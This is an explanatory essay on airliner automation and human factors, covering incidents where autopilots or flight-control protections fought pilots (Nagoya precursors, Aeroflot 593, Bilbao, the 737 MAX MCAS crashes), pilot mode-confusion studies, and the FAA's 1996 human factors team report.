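Airbus and the airlines had seen pilots push against an engaged autopilot three times before the Nagoya accident. In March 1985 the crew of an A300-600, apparently believing the autopilot was off, pushed the aircraft below the altitude the autopilot was holding. The stabilizer went to its nose-up limit, and the aircraft slowed to 119 knots before the captain recovered it. At Helsinki in January 1989, the captain of an older A300 accidentally triggered the go levers at 860 feet. He pushed against the autopilot to spare his passengers an abrupt pull-up. The nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before he and the first officer trimmed the stabilizer by hand.

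The most extreme case occurred near Moscow on February 11, 1991, when controllers told an Interflug A310 to go around. The aircraft was light and climbed fast, so the pilot pushed the column to reduce the climb, and the autopilot trimmed nose-up against him. The force on the column did not disconnect the autopilot until it switched automatically to altitude-capture mode. By then the elevators were at 14 degrees nose-down and the stabilizer at 12 degrees nose-up, thrust was high, and nobody was correcting the trim. The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dropped to about 1,500 feet, climbed again and repeated the cycle, going higher each time until it reached 11,755 feet. In the fourth descent the crew ended the cycle by reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday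 11 February 1991* lists 109 people aboard and no deaths.

These crews were often wrong about whether the autopilot was on. The 1985 crew seem to have thought it was off when it was on, and the pilots at both Helsinki and Moscow thought it was still on after it had disconnected. Counting Nagoya, four crews in nine years pushed against an autopilot until the stabilizer was far out of trim. Bad training might explain one case, but after four it is more reasonable to conclude that pilots push on the column when an aircraft climbs against their wishes, and that the design had to allow for it.

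Airbus changed the design slowly. After the 1985 incident, it developed the disconnection at 15 kilograms of force, which French regulators approved in 1988, but this did not work in go-around mode. On June 24, 1993, after the Helsinki and Moscow incidents, Airbus offered airlines a modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet, but classed it as "recommended" rather than mandatory. China Airlines received the bulletin that July and decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair, but none went in for repair before the accident.

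The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya and prevented the out-of-trim condition. This is very probably right. According to Airbus's bulletin to pilots, overpowering the elevators took a push of about 20 kilograms, so the first officer was most likely already pushing harder than the modification required, and he was well above 400 feet. The commission criticized Airbus for taking three to four years to respond to the incidents and for not explaining their technical background to airlines. It also thought the French authorities should have ordered the change earlier.

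The commission faulted the captain for taking over late and both pilots for poor coordination. Their training had also been uneven. The first officer's instructor had checked off a simulator exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, but the commission could not establish what the exercise involved. The captain's training included no such exercise, and he had trained in another airline's simulator, which reportedly did not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

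France ordered the modification four months after the accident. The NTSB (1994), the US accident investigation board, went further and asked the FAA for autopilots that disconnect under a pilot's input at any altitude and in any mode, and for a clear alert whenever the stabilizer moves, whatever commanded it. The request addressed a gap in Airbus's fix, which still allowed the autopilot to trim against the pilot below 400 feet. A later certification rule dealt with autopilot override more generally.

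### Aeroflot 593: half an autopilot

A month before Nagoya, on March 23, 1994, an Aeroflot A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong went out of control over Siberia after its autopilot partly disconnected, and all 75 people aboard died. During the cruise, the captain let his children sit in the left-hand seat. He showed his daughter how the autopilot changes heading and, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A310-304 F-OGQS, Wednesday 23 March 1994*, intended to repeat the demonstration for his son. The 16-year-old accidentally disconnected the autopilot's roll control. Its pitch control stayed active and kept holding the altitude, according to AeroInside's *Aeroflot A313 near Novosibirsk on Mar 23rd 1994*. A light showed the change, but there was no audible warning.

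An autopilot that holds altitude without controlling bank can take an aircraft toward a stall. In a level turn, the wings must support the aircraft's weight and also pull it around the turn, so at a bank angle φ they must produce 1/cos φ times the lift of straight flight, which is 1.4 times at 45 degrees and twice at 60 degrees. The autopilot gets the extra lift by raising the nose, which increases the angle of attack and slows the aircraft, while nothing stops the bank from steepening.

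The Aeroflot pilots would have been better off with no autopilot at all. The Nagoya crew could at least read the active mode on the display and feel strong resistance in the column. A disconnected roll channel offers no resistance, and an aircraft can roll too slowly for people in a dark cockpit to feel it. The Aeroflot accident is therefore a reason to make an autopilot disconnect completely, with a sound, when someone overpowers part of it. The drawback is that a brief bump of the controls could then leave a crew flying the aircraft by hand when they were not expecting to.

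### Bilbao: a protection that limited the flare

On February 7, 2001, an Iberia A320 was landing at Bilbao in gusts. FlightGlobal reports that an updraft hit the aircraft at about 200 feet and the crew lowered the nose to compensate. At 50 feet it entered a downdraft and lost airspeed, and a sink-rate warning sounded. Both pilots pulled back and applied go-around thrust. But the A320, unlike the A300 and A310, has hard envelope protection, which reduced the nose-up movement of the elevators. The aircraft hit the runway while descending at about 1,200 feet per minute. The nose gear collapsed and the aircraft slid for about 1,000 meters. Everyone survived.

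The Spanish investigators, quoted by Aviation Safety Network, found that the protection "prevented the aeroplane from pitching up and flaring during the landing." They attributed its activation to gusts, windshear and simultaneous sidestick movements by both pilots, a combination the designers had not considered. According to FlightGlobal, the analysis showed that the protection was oversensitive to sudden changes in angle of attack combined with rapid sidestick movements, and Airbus set out to modify it for the second time. *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001* records that the change became mandatory.

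At Nagoya the automation was set to a goal that the crew didn't share, but at Bilbao both the pilots and the designers wanted to avoid a stall and a hard landing. The designers had decided in advance that a stall was the greater danger. That ranking is right for most of a flight, because a stall is far worse than a slow response to the stick. But in the last second before touchdown, if the aircraft is already sinking fast, using the remaining lift may matter more than preventing a stall. The pilots had no time to switch off the stall protection, and the only sign that it was active was the aircraft's failure to respond.

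### The 737 MAX: trim that came back

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019. On both flights, false readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor caused the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to move the stabilizer nose-down repeatedly. Code7700, a pilot-training site, describes MCAS as part of a trim system that works when the autopilot is not engaged. So disconnecting the autopilot, which was the right first step at Nagoya, would not have stopped MCAS.

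Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft's handling acceptable for certification when its nose was high. The original design let MCAS move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, and Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found the stabilizer could then move much further than originally specified. The investigators also found that Boeing's design and certification work had not adequately considered the likelihood of a loss of control.

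MCAS could activate repeatedly, moving the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees each time. A pilot could interrupt it and trim the nose back up with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still indicated a high angle of attack five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could activate again. A pilot could stay in control by trimming back fully each time, but with only partial corrections the nose-down trim would build up. On the Lion Air flight, the captain made large corrections and kept the aircraft flying. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short.

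Pulling the column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, pulling back while the stabilizer was trimming nose-down operated a switch that stopped the trim motor. Boeing disabled that switch for MCAS because MCAS was meant to work in maneuvers where the pilot would already be pulling. The pull still moved the elevators, but, as at Nagoya, they could not counteract a stabilizer so far out of trim. *Lion Air Flight 610*, a web summary of the case, reports that the first officer pulled with 103 pounds of force near the end of the flight.

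Crews could regain control of the stabilizer with two cutout switches that cut electric power to the trim motor. A different Lion Air crew had done this in the same aircraft the day before the accident and had flown on to Jakarta. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but late, when the aircraft was out of trim and flying fast. *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* explains that the switches on the MAX disabled the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS, so the crew could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand. Air loads on the tail at high speed make that wheel very hard to turn. The crew restored electric power, MCAS trimmed nose-down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

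Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The NTSB, as quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, held that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps* (2022), it also faulted the crew for not disconnecting the autothrottle and reducing power when the overspeed warning sounded. Lower speed would have made the column and the trim wheel easier to move. The French investigation agency, the BEA (2023), agreed with Ethiopia's investigators about MCAS's contribution but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before MCAS activated.

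The NTSB's claim may be true, but that would not make the design acceptable. The NTSB pointed out that Boeing had told operators about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian accident, so the Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air pilots lacked. But Aviation Week reports that regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions and did not require formal training. The Ethiopian crew also had to sort out false stall and airspeed warnings at low altitude while the trim kept moving. Of the three airline crews known to have faced this fault, only one landed. Three crews are too few to estimate how an average crew would do, but this is a poor result for a procedure that was supposed to be the safeguard. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, examines Boeing's assumptions about how quickly crews would recognize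 such a failure and trim out the control forces. Separate inquiries looked at how the FAA had certified the aircraft.

Boeing changed MCAS to address these problems. The function now activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the column. A similar limit would have helped at Nagoya by stopping the A300-600's autopilot from trimming the stabilizer beyond what the elevators could balance.

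### Hard and soft limits in service

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners use soft limits, while Airbus's use hard ones. On the 777 and 787, the control wheel pushes back when a pilot banks past about 35 degrees, and the column becomes heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall. Given this approach, it is odd that Boeing built a trim function that pilots could not overcome with the column.

The best argument for a hard limit is that a pilot in an emergency can command the aircraft's maximum performance without having to judge where the stall begins. In January 2009 a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese. Its crew landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone aboard survived. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit early, which kept the flight control computers fully powered. The NTSB concluded that this improved the outcome partly because it preserved the envelope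 protections, including the one against stalling. The stall protection also weakened the captain's nose-up commands in the last seconds before touchdown, somewhat as it had at Bilbao.

In a less famous event in July 2012, an Air France A321 slowed on its approach to Paris Charles de Gaulle without the crew noticing, until the angle-of-attack protection triggered. The flight ended without damage, according to BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). An automatic limit is most useful in cases like this, when pilots don't know they need it. But the event doesn't prove that the protection saved the aircraft, because the crew might have noticed the speed in time without it, and a heavier control column might have alerted them just as well.

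Soft limits look better when the computer is wrong. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes a November 2014 flight in which two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors stuck at nearly constant readings during the climb out of Bilbao. The captain noticed the protected range on the speed display rising unusually fast. After the copilot disconnected the autopilot, the stall protection lowered the nose although the aircraft was not close to a stall, and the sidestick could not fully cancel the command. The captain leveled the aircraft by holding the stick back. With help from maintenance staff on the ground, the crew then switched off an air data unit, which put the flight controls into a mode without that protection. A soft limit would have let them override the false command directly.

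As with the MAX crews, a false angle-of-attack reading led the automation to lower the nose against the Pamplona pilots' commands, but the Pamplona crew had far more height and had time to consult engineers. A remedy that requires knowing which computer to switch off is little use near the ground. Hard limits therefore need better sensors and more thorough testing of unusual combinations than soft limits do, because the pilot cannot make up for what the designers missed.

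Comparing accident totals for Airbus and Boeing would not show which kind of limit is safer, because their aircraft differ in many other ways and airlines rarely file a public report when a limit prevents a stall. The cases do show that either kind can be reasonable when the system has good data. They also show that a pilot with authority over the elevators can still lose control of pitch if something else can move the stabilizer far enough.

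| Event | Who held authority | How the crew could know it | How they could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya, A300-600, 1994 | The pilot over the elevators; the autopilot over the stabilizer | Mode display, heavy column, trim indicators and wheels in a dark cockpit; no trim warning | Disconnect the autopilot, then trim nose-down |
| Moscow, A310, 1991 | Split as at Nagoya, then the pilots alone after the autopilot disconnected | Trim indicators; the crew believed the autopilot was still on | Reduce thrust and trim nose-down |
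| Aeroflot 593, A310, 1994 | The autopilot over pitch; nobody over bank | A light without a sound; the bank angle on the attitude display | Disconnect the rest of the autopilot and level the wings |
| Bilbao, A320, 2001 | The flight control computers, which limited the pilots' nose-up command | The aircraft's failure to respond | No practical way before touchdown |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The pilots over the elevators; MCAS over the stabilizer, except while a pilot trimmed and for five seconds afterward | Moving trim wheels and growing column force; pilots knew little about MCAS before the first accident | Trim back fully, then use the cutout switches while the aircraft is slow enough to trim by hand |
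| Pamplona, A321, 2014 | The flight control computers, acting on false readings | The rising band on the speed display and a nose-down command in normal flight | Hold the stick back, then switch off an air data unit |

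## What did studies of pilots at work find?

Accident investigators study flights that went badly wrong, so they can't tell how often automation confuses crews on ordinary flights. From the mid-1980s, researchers tried to find out by questioning airline pilots, watching them train, testing them in simulators and reading the incident reports they filed.

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, an early "glass cockpit" airliner in which computer screens replaced many of the dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, on errors and on their ability to manage the flight. Wiener surveyed volunteers in 1986, when 166 pilots responded, and again in 1987, when 133 did. In the second survey, after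 at least a year on the aircraft, more than half agreed that "there are still things that happen that surprise me," and about a fifth said they still didn't understand some modes and features of the FMS. According to Wiener, the three questions pilots asked most often in these cockpits were what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next.

The statement about surprises is easy to agree with, since a pilot could honestly do so whether the FMS puzzled them once a year or on every flight. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, found the result striking but wanted a study of pilots at different levels of experience to show when they feel they have mastered an aircraft.

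### What surprised the pilots

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put Wiener's two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and asked them to describe each surprise in detail. They sent the survey to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied, with an average of 944 hours on the type. Two-thirds said the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent said there were modes or features they didn't understand, more than double the share Wiener found. Earlier experience with a glass cockpit seemed to reduce surprises. Of the 104 pilots without it, 72 percent reported surprises, compared with 42 percent of the 19 who had it.

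Only 15 percent of pilots replied, and these percentages may be too high because pilots with something to report have more reason to reply. Their accounts are more useful than the percentages. The largest group, 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation, in which the FMS computes a climb or descent and flies it. Another 54 concerned typing data into the FMS. The airline was running three versions of the software, which required different formats for the same altitude restriction, and the "Invalid Entry" message did not help pilots find the right one.

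One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude in the FMS. When they reached the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level, although the autopilot, the autothrottle and vertical navigation were all engaged. The speed fell from 280 knots to 190 while the pilots worked out why it had not descended. When they started the descent themselves, the FMS commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which caused an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

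Another 28 reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that the aircraft could not fly at a suitable speed. The automation then switched modes to protect the speed, which could dramatically change the rate of climb or descent.

Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 over fifteen simulator sessions. The crews picked up the basics within the first few sessions. Their later mistakes came from not understanding how the parts of the system fitted together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a takeoff, then fail to apply that knowledge when the crew had to abort one. Pilots also treated the mode control panel and the FMS keyboard as two separate systems, and switched to the panel when the keyboard became too much work. Crews often found it harder to move between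 levels of automation than to go from automatic to manual flight.

Sarter and Woods found much the same difficulties in a survey of pilots and in a study of crews in training. The survey depended on what pilots remembered and chose to report, and the crews in training were still learning. Because the two methods gave similar results, it is unlikely that poor memory or inexperience produced the difficulties. Neither method shows how often a difficulty arises per flight.

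### Descending in the wrong mode

A mode error is an action that would be correct in one mode but has a different effect in the active mode. Pilots are vulnerable to mode errors when they lack mode awareness, which *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) defines as knowledge and understanding of what the automation is doing and will do. The crash of an Air Inter A320 on approach to Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people, probably involved a mode error.

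The approach could be flown as a steady descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The A320's panel had one knob and one small window for two descent modes, flight path angle and vertical speed, and a push-button switched between them. A pilot who wanted 3.3 degrees turned the knob until the window showed two 3s. In flight path angle mode, the aircraft would then descend at about 1,000 feet per minute. In vertical speed mode, it would descend at 3,300 feet per minute, more than three times as fast, even though the pilot saw the expected digits.

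The panel and the top of the main flight display did show an abbreviation for the active mode, and Vakil (1996), in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, mentions a decimal point in the window. But a pilot who has just dialed in the right number has little reason to look for a decimal point. The Strasbourg crew did not recognize the problem in the roughly 47 seconds before impact. Crews had made the same mistake at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 but recovered. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits.

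Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether other pilots would have noticed. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches while watching for the runway through a head-up display, a glass screen that shows flight data in the pilot's forward view. Like the one in the Strasbourg aircraft, it did not show the autopilot mode. The researchers told the pilots the study was about landing in poor visibility. The pilots called out the settings they wanted, and an experimenter acting as the second pilot entered them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly selected vertical speed mode, and the aircraft began to descend at 3,200 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.2 degrees.

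One pilot noticed at once and asked for the correct mode. Another took over safely after the aircraft had lost about 1,500 feet. Six took over only about 500 feet above the ground, too late to avoid hitting it, and four did nothing before the simulated crash. All twelve were confused and worried by the steep descent and the rising speed. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, which treated the symptoms, but only one recognized that the mode was wrong.

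The ten failures out of twelve can't serve as an estimate for airline flying, because none of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display before, the researchers had deliberately drawn their attention outside, and the simulator gave no ground proximity warning. The experimenter also chose the mode, so the study didn't measure how often pilots choose the wrong one. It does show that experienced pilots can see that something is badly wrong and still not connect it with the mode, even when the mode's abbreviation is on the screens.

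### Strong and silent

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on their surveys and simulator work to describe cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent" and difficult to direct when time is short. The automation can carry out a long series of maneuvers without new instructions, but it gives the crew little feedback about what it is doing. On the China Airlines 747 in 1985, for example, the autopilot's corrections for the failed engine hid how close the autopilot was to the limit of its control.

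In Woods and Sarter's account, an automation surprise begins when a pilot makes a wrong entry or the automation changes mode by itself, leaving the crew with a mistaken idea of what the aircraft will do. Crews seldom discover the mistake from the mode displays. They usually notice it when the aircraft flies past the start of its descent or through the altitude where it should have leveled off, and by then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the danger greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and the feedback was weak.

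Only the second condition is about the pilot, and training can reduce it. However, training managers told Woods and Sarter that they didn't have enough time to teach the systems fully, so they taught a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in regular airline service. In their 2000 study, which simulated complete flights, Sarter and Woods also wrote that poor mode awareness was not simply a pilot problem.

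### What 184 incident reports can show

In *Mode Awareness in Advanced Autoflight Systems*, Vakil, Hansman and colleagues at MIT (1995) examined confidential reports from 1990 to 1994 that pilots had sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in return for a degree of amnesty. They searched for 14 keywords, such as "mode," "capture" and "FMS," and classed 184 of the 300 resulting reports as mode awareness problems. In these, the automation had done something the pilots did not expect, failed to do something they expected, or done it in an unexpected way.

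In Vakil's thesis, problems with the vertical path or the speed made up 62.7 percent of the reports. (Aviation Week's *Incidents Reveal Mode Confusion* put the vertical share at 74 percent, perhaps because it left out reports that involved both directions.) The most common causes were programming errors, mode transitions and insufficient understanding of the automation.

Vakil had a good explanation for the vertical problems. To follow a heading, the autopilot only has to bank the aircraft, but to climb or descend it has to control both pitch and thrust, whose roles change with the mode. Yet pilots get better information about the simpler task. A map shows the aircraft and its planned route, so a pilot can see at a glance if the aircraft is leaving the route. The planned descent appears mostly as abbreviations on the flight display and lists of altitudes and speeds on the FMS pages. The team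 concluded that pilots needed better feedback about the vertical path.

The 62.7 percent may still exaggerate the difference. Air traffic control radar measures altitude more precisely than position, so controllers are more likely to catch a pilot who strays vertically, and that pilot has more reason to file a report for the amnesty. Vakil and Hansman also thought programming errors might be overrepresented, because a single typing mistake can prompt a report. Above all, the reports can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported or how many flights passed without one. They are still good evidence of the kinds of trouble crews had.

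### Surprises that do no harm

The best case against alarm comes partly from the researchers themselves. Woods and Sarter wrote that these breakdowns happen occasionally in airline service and usually have no significant consequences. They saw far more trouble in simulators, but researchers write simulator scenarios to include the situations that cause it. In a conference summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener reported that the equipment worked "as advertised" and with high reliability. Boeing's figures, which Vakil and Hansman reproduce with a warning about small numbers, show accident rates generally falling from one generation of airliners to the next.

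More recent evidence on how often mode confusion occurs is thin. *Automation Surprise*, an aviation news digest, describes a survey by the researcher Joris Field in which 145 airline pilots reported an average of two mode confusion events a year each, with vertical navigation again the biggest source. Like Wiener's survey, this one depends on memory, and pilots can't report confusion they never noticed. If the figure is roughly right, mode confusion is rare for any one pilot, at about one event in 150 flights for someone who makes 300 flights a year, but an airline with a thousand pilots would have about 2,000 events a year. Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022) cite a 2013 finding by an FAA and industry group that mode confusion errors continue to occur.

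Few of these events end badly, and Woods and Sarter credited this mostly to the pilots and airlines, who had developed ways around the awkward parts of the automation. Some airlines restricted the use of certain functions, and pilots avoided others or learned when to switch the automation off. An accident also required several other things to go wrong, such as a tired crew, poor teamwork or an unusual situation that training had not covered. This explanation is plausible, but Woods and Sarter did not measure how many events the pilots' skill had kept from ending badly. Many surprises are probably harmless in themselves, such as a descent that starts a minute late in clear air.

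The designers Woods and Sarter spoke to often saw the matter differently. Some said that the equipment had performed as designed and the pilots had behaved erratically, while others pointed to real constraints, such as cost or compatibility with an older cockpit. Woods and Sarter thought that coordination between the pilots and the automation had failed, so it was a mistake to blame either human error or too much automation. They had also worked on the FAA's human factors team, which drew on this research for its 1996 report.

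## What did the FAA's 1996 team conclude?

The FAA set up its human factors team in March 1995, mainly in response to the Nagoya crash. Kathy Abbott of NASA led it with two FAA engineers, Steve Slotte and Don Stimson. The other members included FAA and European test pilots, FAA specialists in airline operations, and René Amalberti, a French human factors specialist. The Europeans represented the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators coordinated their rules. Woods and Sarter advised the team, along with Robert Helmreich of the University of Texas, who studied how crews work together. The team published its conclusions in June 1996 in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*.

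The team's charter was to look for problems in the design and operation of the systems that control an airliner's flight path, and in training for their use, and to identify any problems that called for new rules. The review covered Boeing's 737, 747-400, 757, 767 and 777, Airbus's range from the A300-600 to the A340, three McDonnell Douglas types and two Fokkers. The team had about a year. It read accident reports, pilots' confidential incident reports and research papers, and met with manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and researchers, but ran no experiments.

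Woods and Sarter helped judge evidence they had partly produced, so the team's findings are not a fully independent check on their studies. But the meetings included people with quite different interests, and the team heard concerns about mode awareness on every aircraft type in its charter.

### Why accident rates were not enough

For 20 years, the accident rate for the world's jet airliners had stayed at two or three per million departures, while departures had almost doubled to more than 15 million a year. That works out to 30 to 45 accidents a year across all aircraft types, airlines and causes. If one airline prevented an accident by improving its automation training, nobody could detect the effect in these figures.

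In its meetings, the FAA team also heard many times that a design feature must be safe because it had never caused an accident. But before the Strasbourg crash, two A320 crews had confused the descent modes and recovered, and before the Nagoya crash, an A310 crew near Moscow had struggled against their autopilot and survived. The team called such events precursors, a term it also used for common errors and difficulties in training. It wanted the industry to collect them and use them to measure safety.

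Precursors are much easier to recognize after an accident. Crews make many mistakes that never lead to an accident, and the team had no way to tell in advance which reports matter. The data were also hard to get. Major US airlines had planned to start exchanging safety data on January 22, 1996, but did not, mainly because of legal concerns. Still, a few clear precursors can justify changing a design, as the early mix-ups over the A320's descent modes did.

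The team found that financial concerns also discouraged early action, because an improvement's cost is easier to measure than the accidents it prevents. Airlines often paid for optional changes, while manufacturers often paid for changes that regulators required, so an airline that waited might get the same change at the manufacturer's expense.

### Crews who turned the autopilot on

The team sorted the problems into two groups. One, the management of automation, covers how well pilots understand automation and how they decide when to use it. Many crews had trouble with the difference between controlling speed with the aircraft's pitch and with thrust, although they use both methods when flying by hand. Most people the team consulted agreed the FMS's vertical modes were the hardest to understand, yet some airlines provided very little training on them. David Learmount of Flight International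 reported that Abbott said most pilots learned to handle the automation on the job and needed about a year of airline flying to become competent.

The FAA team described crews in trouble who switched automation on or used more of it. Designers, regulators and training departments had widely assumed that such crews would switch it off, or at least use less of it. On March 31, 1995, a Tarom A310 took off from Bucharest in heavy snow with its autothrottle engaged. The right thrust lever jammed at takeoff thrust while the left one slowly moved back to idle. The uneven thrust rolled the aircraft to the left until it was almost upside down, and it crashed. The pilots had attempted to engage the autopilot in the last moments, as they tried to recover.

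Another crew followed the flight director without checking the aircraft's attitude, let the speed fall too low, and then engaged the autopilot to recover. A third used the autopilot to deal with an overspeed warning. The Nagoya crew had apparently engaged theirs because they were having trouble staying on the glide slope.

This behavior is understandable. Autopilots had become very reliable, and in some emergencies, such as descending after an engine failure in cruise, using one may be safer than flying by hand. The team suspected that pilots under stress had come to trust the automation more than their own flying. But many pilots wrongly believed that the automation would always keep the aircraft within its normal limits, when some systems would let the aircraft slow below the speed at which the stall warning sounds.

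Four cases are too few to show how often crews do this, and the team's explanation was partly a guess. But the cases do show that designers could not rely on pilots to disconnect the autopilot. An autopilot has to be safe with the pilots who actually use it, including those who turn it on when doing so is most dangerous.

### Losing track of the aircraft

The other group of problems concerned situation awareness, which the team defined as knowing the present and future state of the aircraft and its automation. Pilots lost track of the active mode, nearby terrain, or the aircraft's energy. The energy problems were mainly cases where pilots let the aircraft get too slow.

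The number of modes was part of the problem. The team listed five that a pilot could use to descend. No airline that commented used every mode on its aircraft, but each mode had at least one customer who wanted it, so manufacturers kept them all. Manufacturers also used different names for modes that did much the same thing, such as "open descent" on the Airbus A320 and "flight level change" on a Boeing.

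The team rejected a suggestion to simplify the display by leaving out modes that last only a few seconds, such as altitude capture, which levels the aircraft at a selected altitude. It reasoned that the aircraft can behave differently in those seconds. An accident at Toulouse in June 1994 supports the team's view. During a test flight with a simulated engine failure, an A330 switched unexpectedly to altitude-capture mode, which had no protection against excessive pitch. The aircraft lost speed and crashed.

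Autopilots could also hide a developing problem. In 1991 a faulty autopilot rolled an Evergreen 747 so slowly that the crew did not feel it. They noticed only when the navigation system's failure lights came on, and by then the aircraft had banked more than 90 degrees.

The team was less sure what to do about feedback. On the newer Airbuses, the thrust levers stay still when the autothrottle changes thrust, and neither pilot can feel the other's sidestick movements. Airbus had added visual cues instead, and argued that moving levers could mislead because they show only the commanded thrust. The team found strong opinions on both sides and too little data to settle the question.

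### Five deficiencies

The FAA team blamed these vulnerabilities on five deficiencies in the aviation system. The first was poor communication. Airlines complained that manufacturers told them a problem was unique to their airline when others might have it too, while manufacturers complained that airlines sent them too little data.

The team also faulted the processes for designing and approving aircraft. Manufacturers often brought in human factors specialists after deciding what a system would do. Regulators evaluated the flight deck mainly in flight tests near the end of the process, when changes were expensive, so the remedy for a problem was sometimes a new procedure for pilots.

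Regulators also lacked criteria and tools. The certification rules covered the crew's workload but barely addressed whether a design led pilots into error. Knowledge was also lacking. The team visited four aircraft manufacturers and an avionics company, and none had given its designers a comprehensive written set of human-centered principles, though two of the aircraft manufacturers published one soon afterward.

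Finally, the industry understood too little about culture. In a survey by Helmreich and his colleagues, 32 to 84 percent of pilots, depending on their national culture, thought their airline expected them always to use automation. The team admitted that it had studied culture only briefly, but such a wide range makes it risky to design for one typical pilot.

### Fifty-one recommendations

The team made 51 recommendations under eight headings.

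| Heading | Number | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of and incentives for safety | 3 | Collect precursors, investigate why people make errors, and reward safer design and training |
| Management of automation | 5 | Explain automation philosophies, say when to use the autopilot, and review existing autopilots for hazards |
| Situation awareness | 9 | Improve feedback and terrain awareness, and standardize controls and mode names |
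| Communication and coordination | 10 | Share incident data, and fit air traffic procedures to automated aircraft |
| Processes for design, regulation and training | 3 | Write a design guide, review human performance in certification, and continue pilots' training |
| Criteria, standards, methods and tools | 4 | Evaluate designs for error, and update the rules on autopilots and warnings |
| Knowledge and skills | 13 | Put human factors experts on design and certification teams, and revise pilot training and tests |
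| Culture and language | 4 | Study cultural differences, and simplify messages and manuals |

FlightGlobal noted that some of the team's requests, such as better exchange of information about incidents, recur under several headings. The team chose not to rank its recommendations because it feared that the FAA would carry out only the top few. It left the priorities to a follow-on group, so the FAA, which had a limited budget, had no guidance on where to start.

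Six of the recommendations set out tasks that would put the principles of human-centered automation into practice. In Processes-1, the FAA team recommended that an industry group write a guide for designers. The team wanted designers to identify the crew's tasks, including the mental ones, and the information each task requires. Human factors specialists would take part from the beginning. Designers would consider pilots' opinions, but they would also have to observe suitable pilots working through structured scenarios.

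Recommendation Processes-2 called for a rule requiring regulators to review human performance throughout an aircraft's development. The manufacturer would have to show that crews with different experience, training and cultures could use the flight deck in the conditions they would meet in service. An earlier approval would not automatically set a precedent. The review would also cover later modifications by other companies, which may not know the assumptions behind the original design.

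Criteria-1 would require manufacturers and regulators to look for features that predictably lead crews into error, and to work out the consequences. The team considered this as important as the existing analysis of workload. It did not expect to eliminate error, since that would also eliminate the flexibility that makes people useful. It thought such an analysis might have identified the A320's confusing descent display, but that is doubtful, because someone had already raised the issue during certification. The people involved believed that the mode display elsewhere in the cockpit, and the crew's monitoring of the descent, would make up for it. They needed to test that belief, for example in a simulator trial where pilots did not know what the researchers were looking for, and Processes-2 comes closer to requiring such a test.

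In Criteria-3, the team asked for a new autopilot standard, written with the help of human factors specialists, that would address envelope protection, the number and complexity of modes, and how clearly the cockpit displays them. The team also wanted interim guidance on autopilots that could put an aircraft badly out of trim when a pilot opposed them. European regulators had already changed their position on this. According to Learmount, they had originally insisted that force on the control column should not disconnect the A300-600's autopilot in go-around mode. They saw the automatic go-around as an emergency maneuver during a landing in almost no visibility, and thought pilots should interrupt it only on purpose. The JAA dropped the requirement in March 1996 because of what investigators had found at Nagoya.

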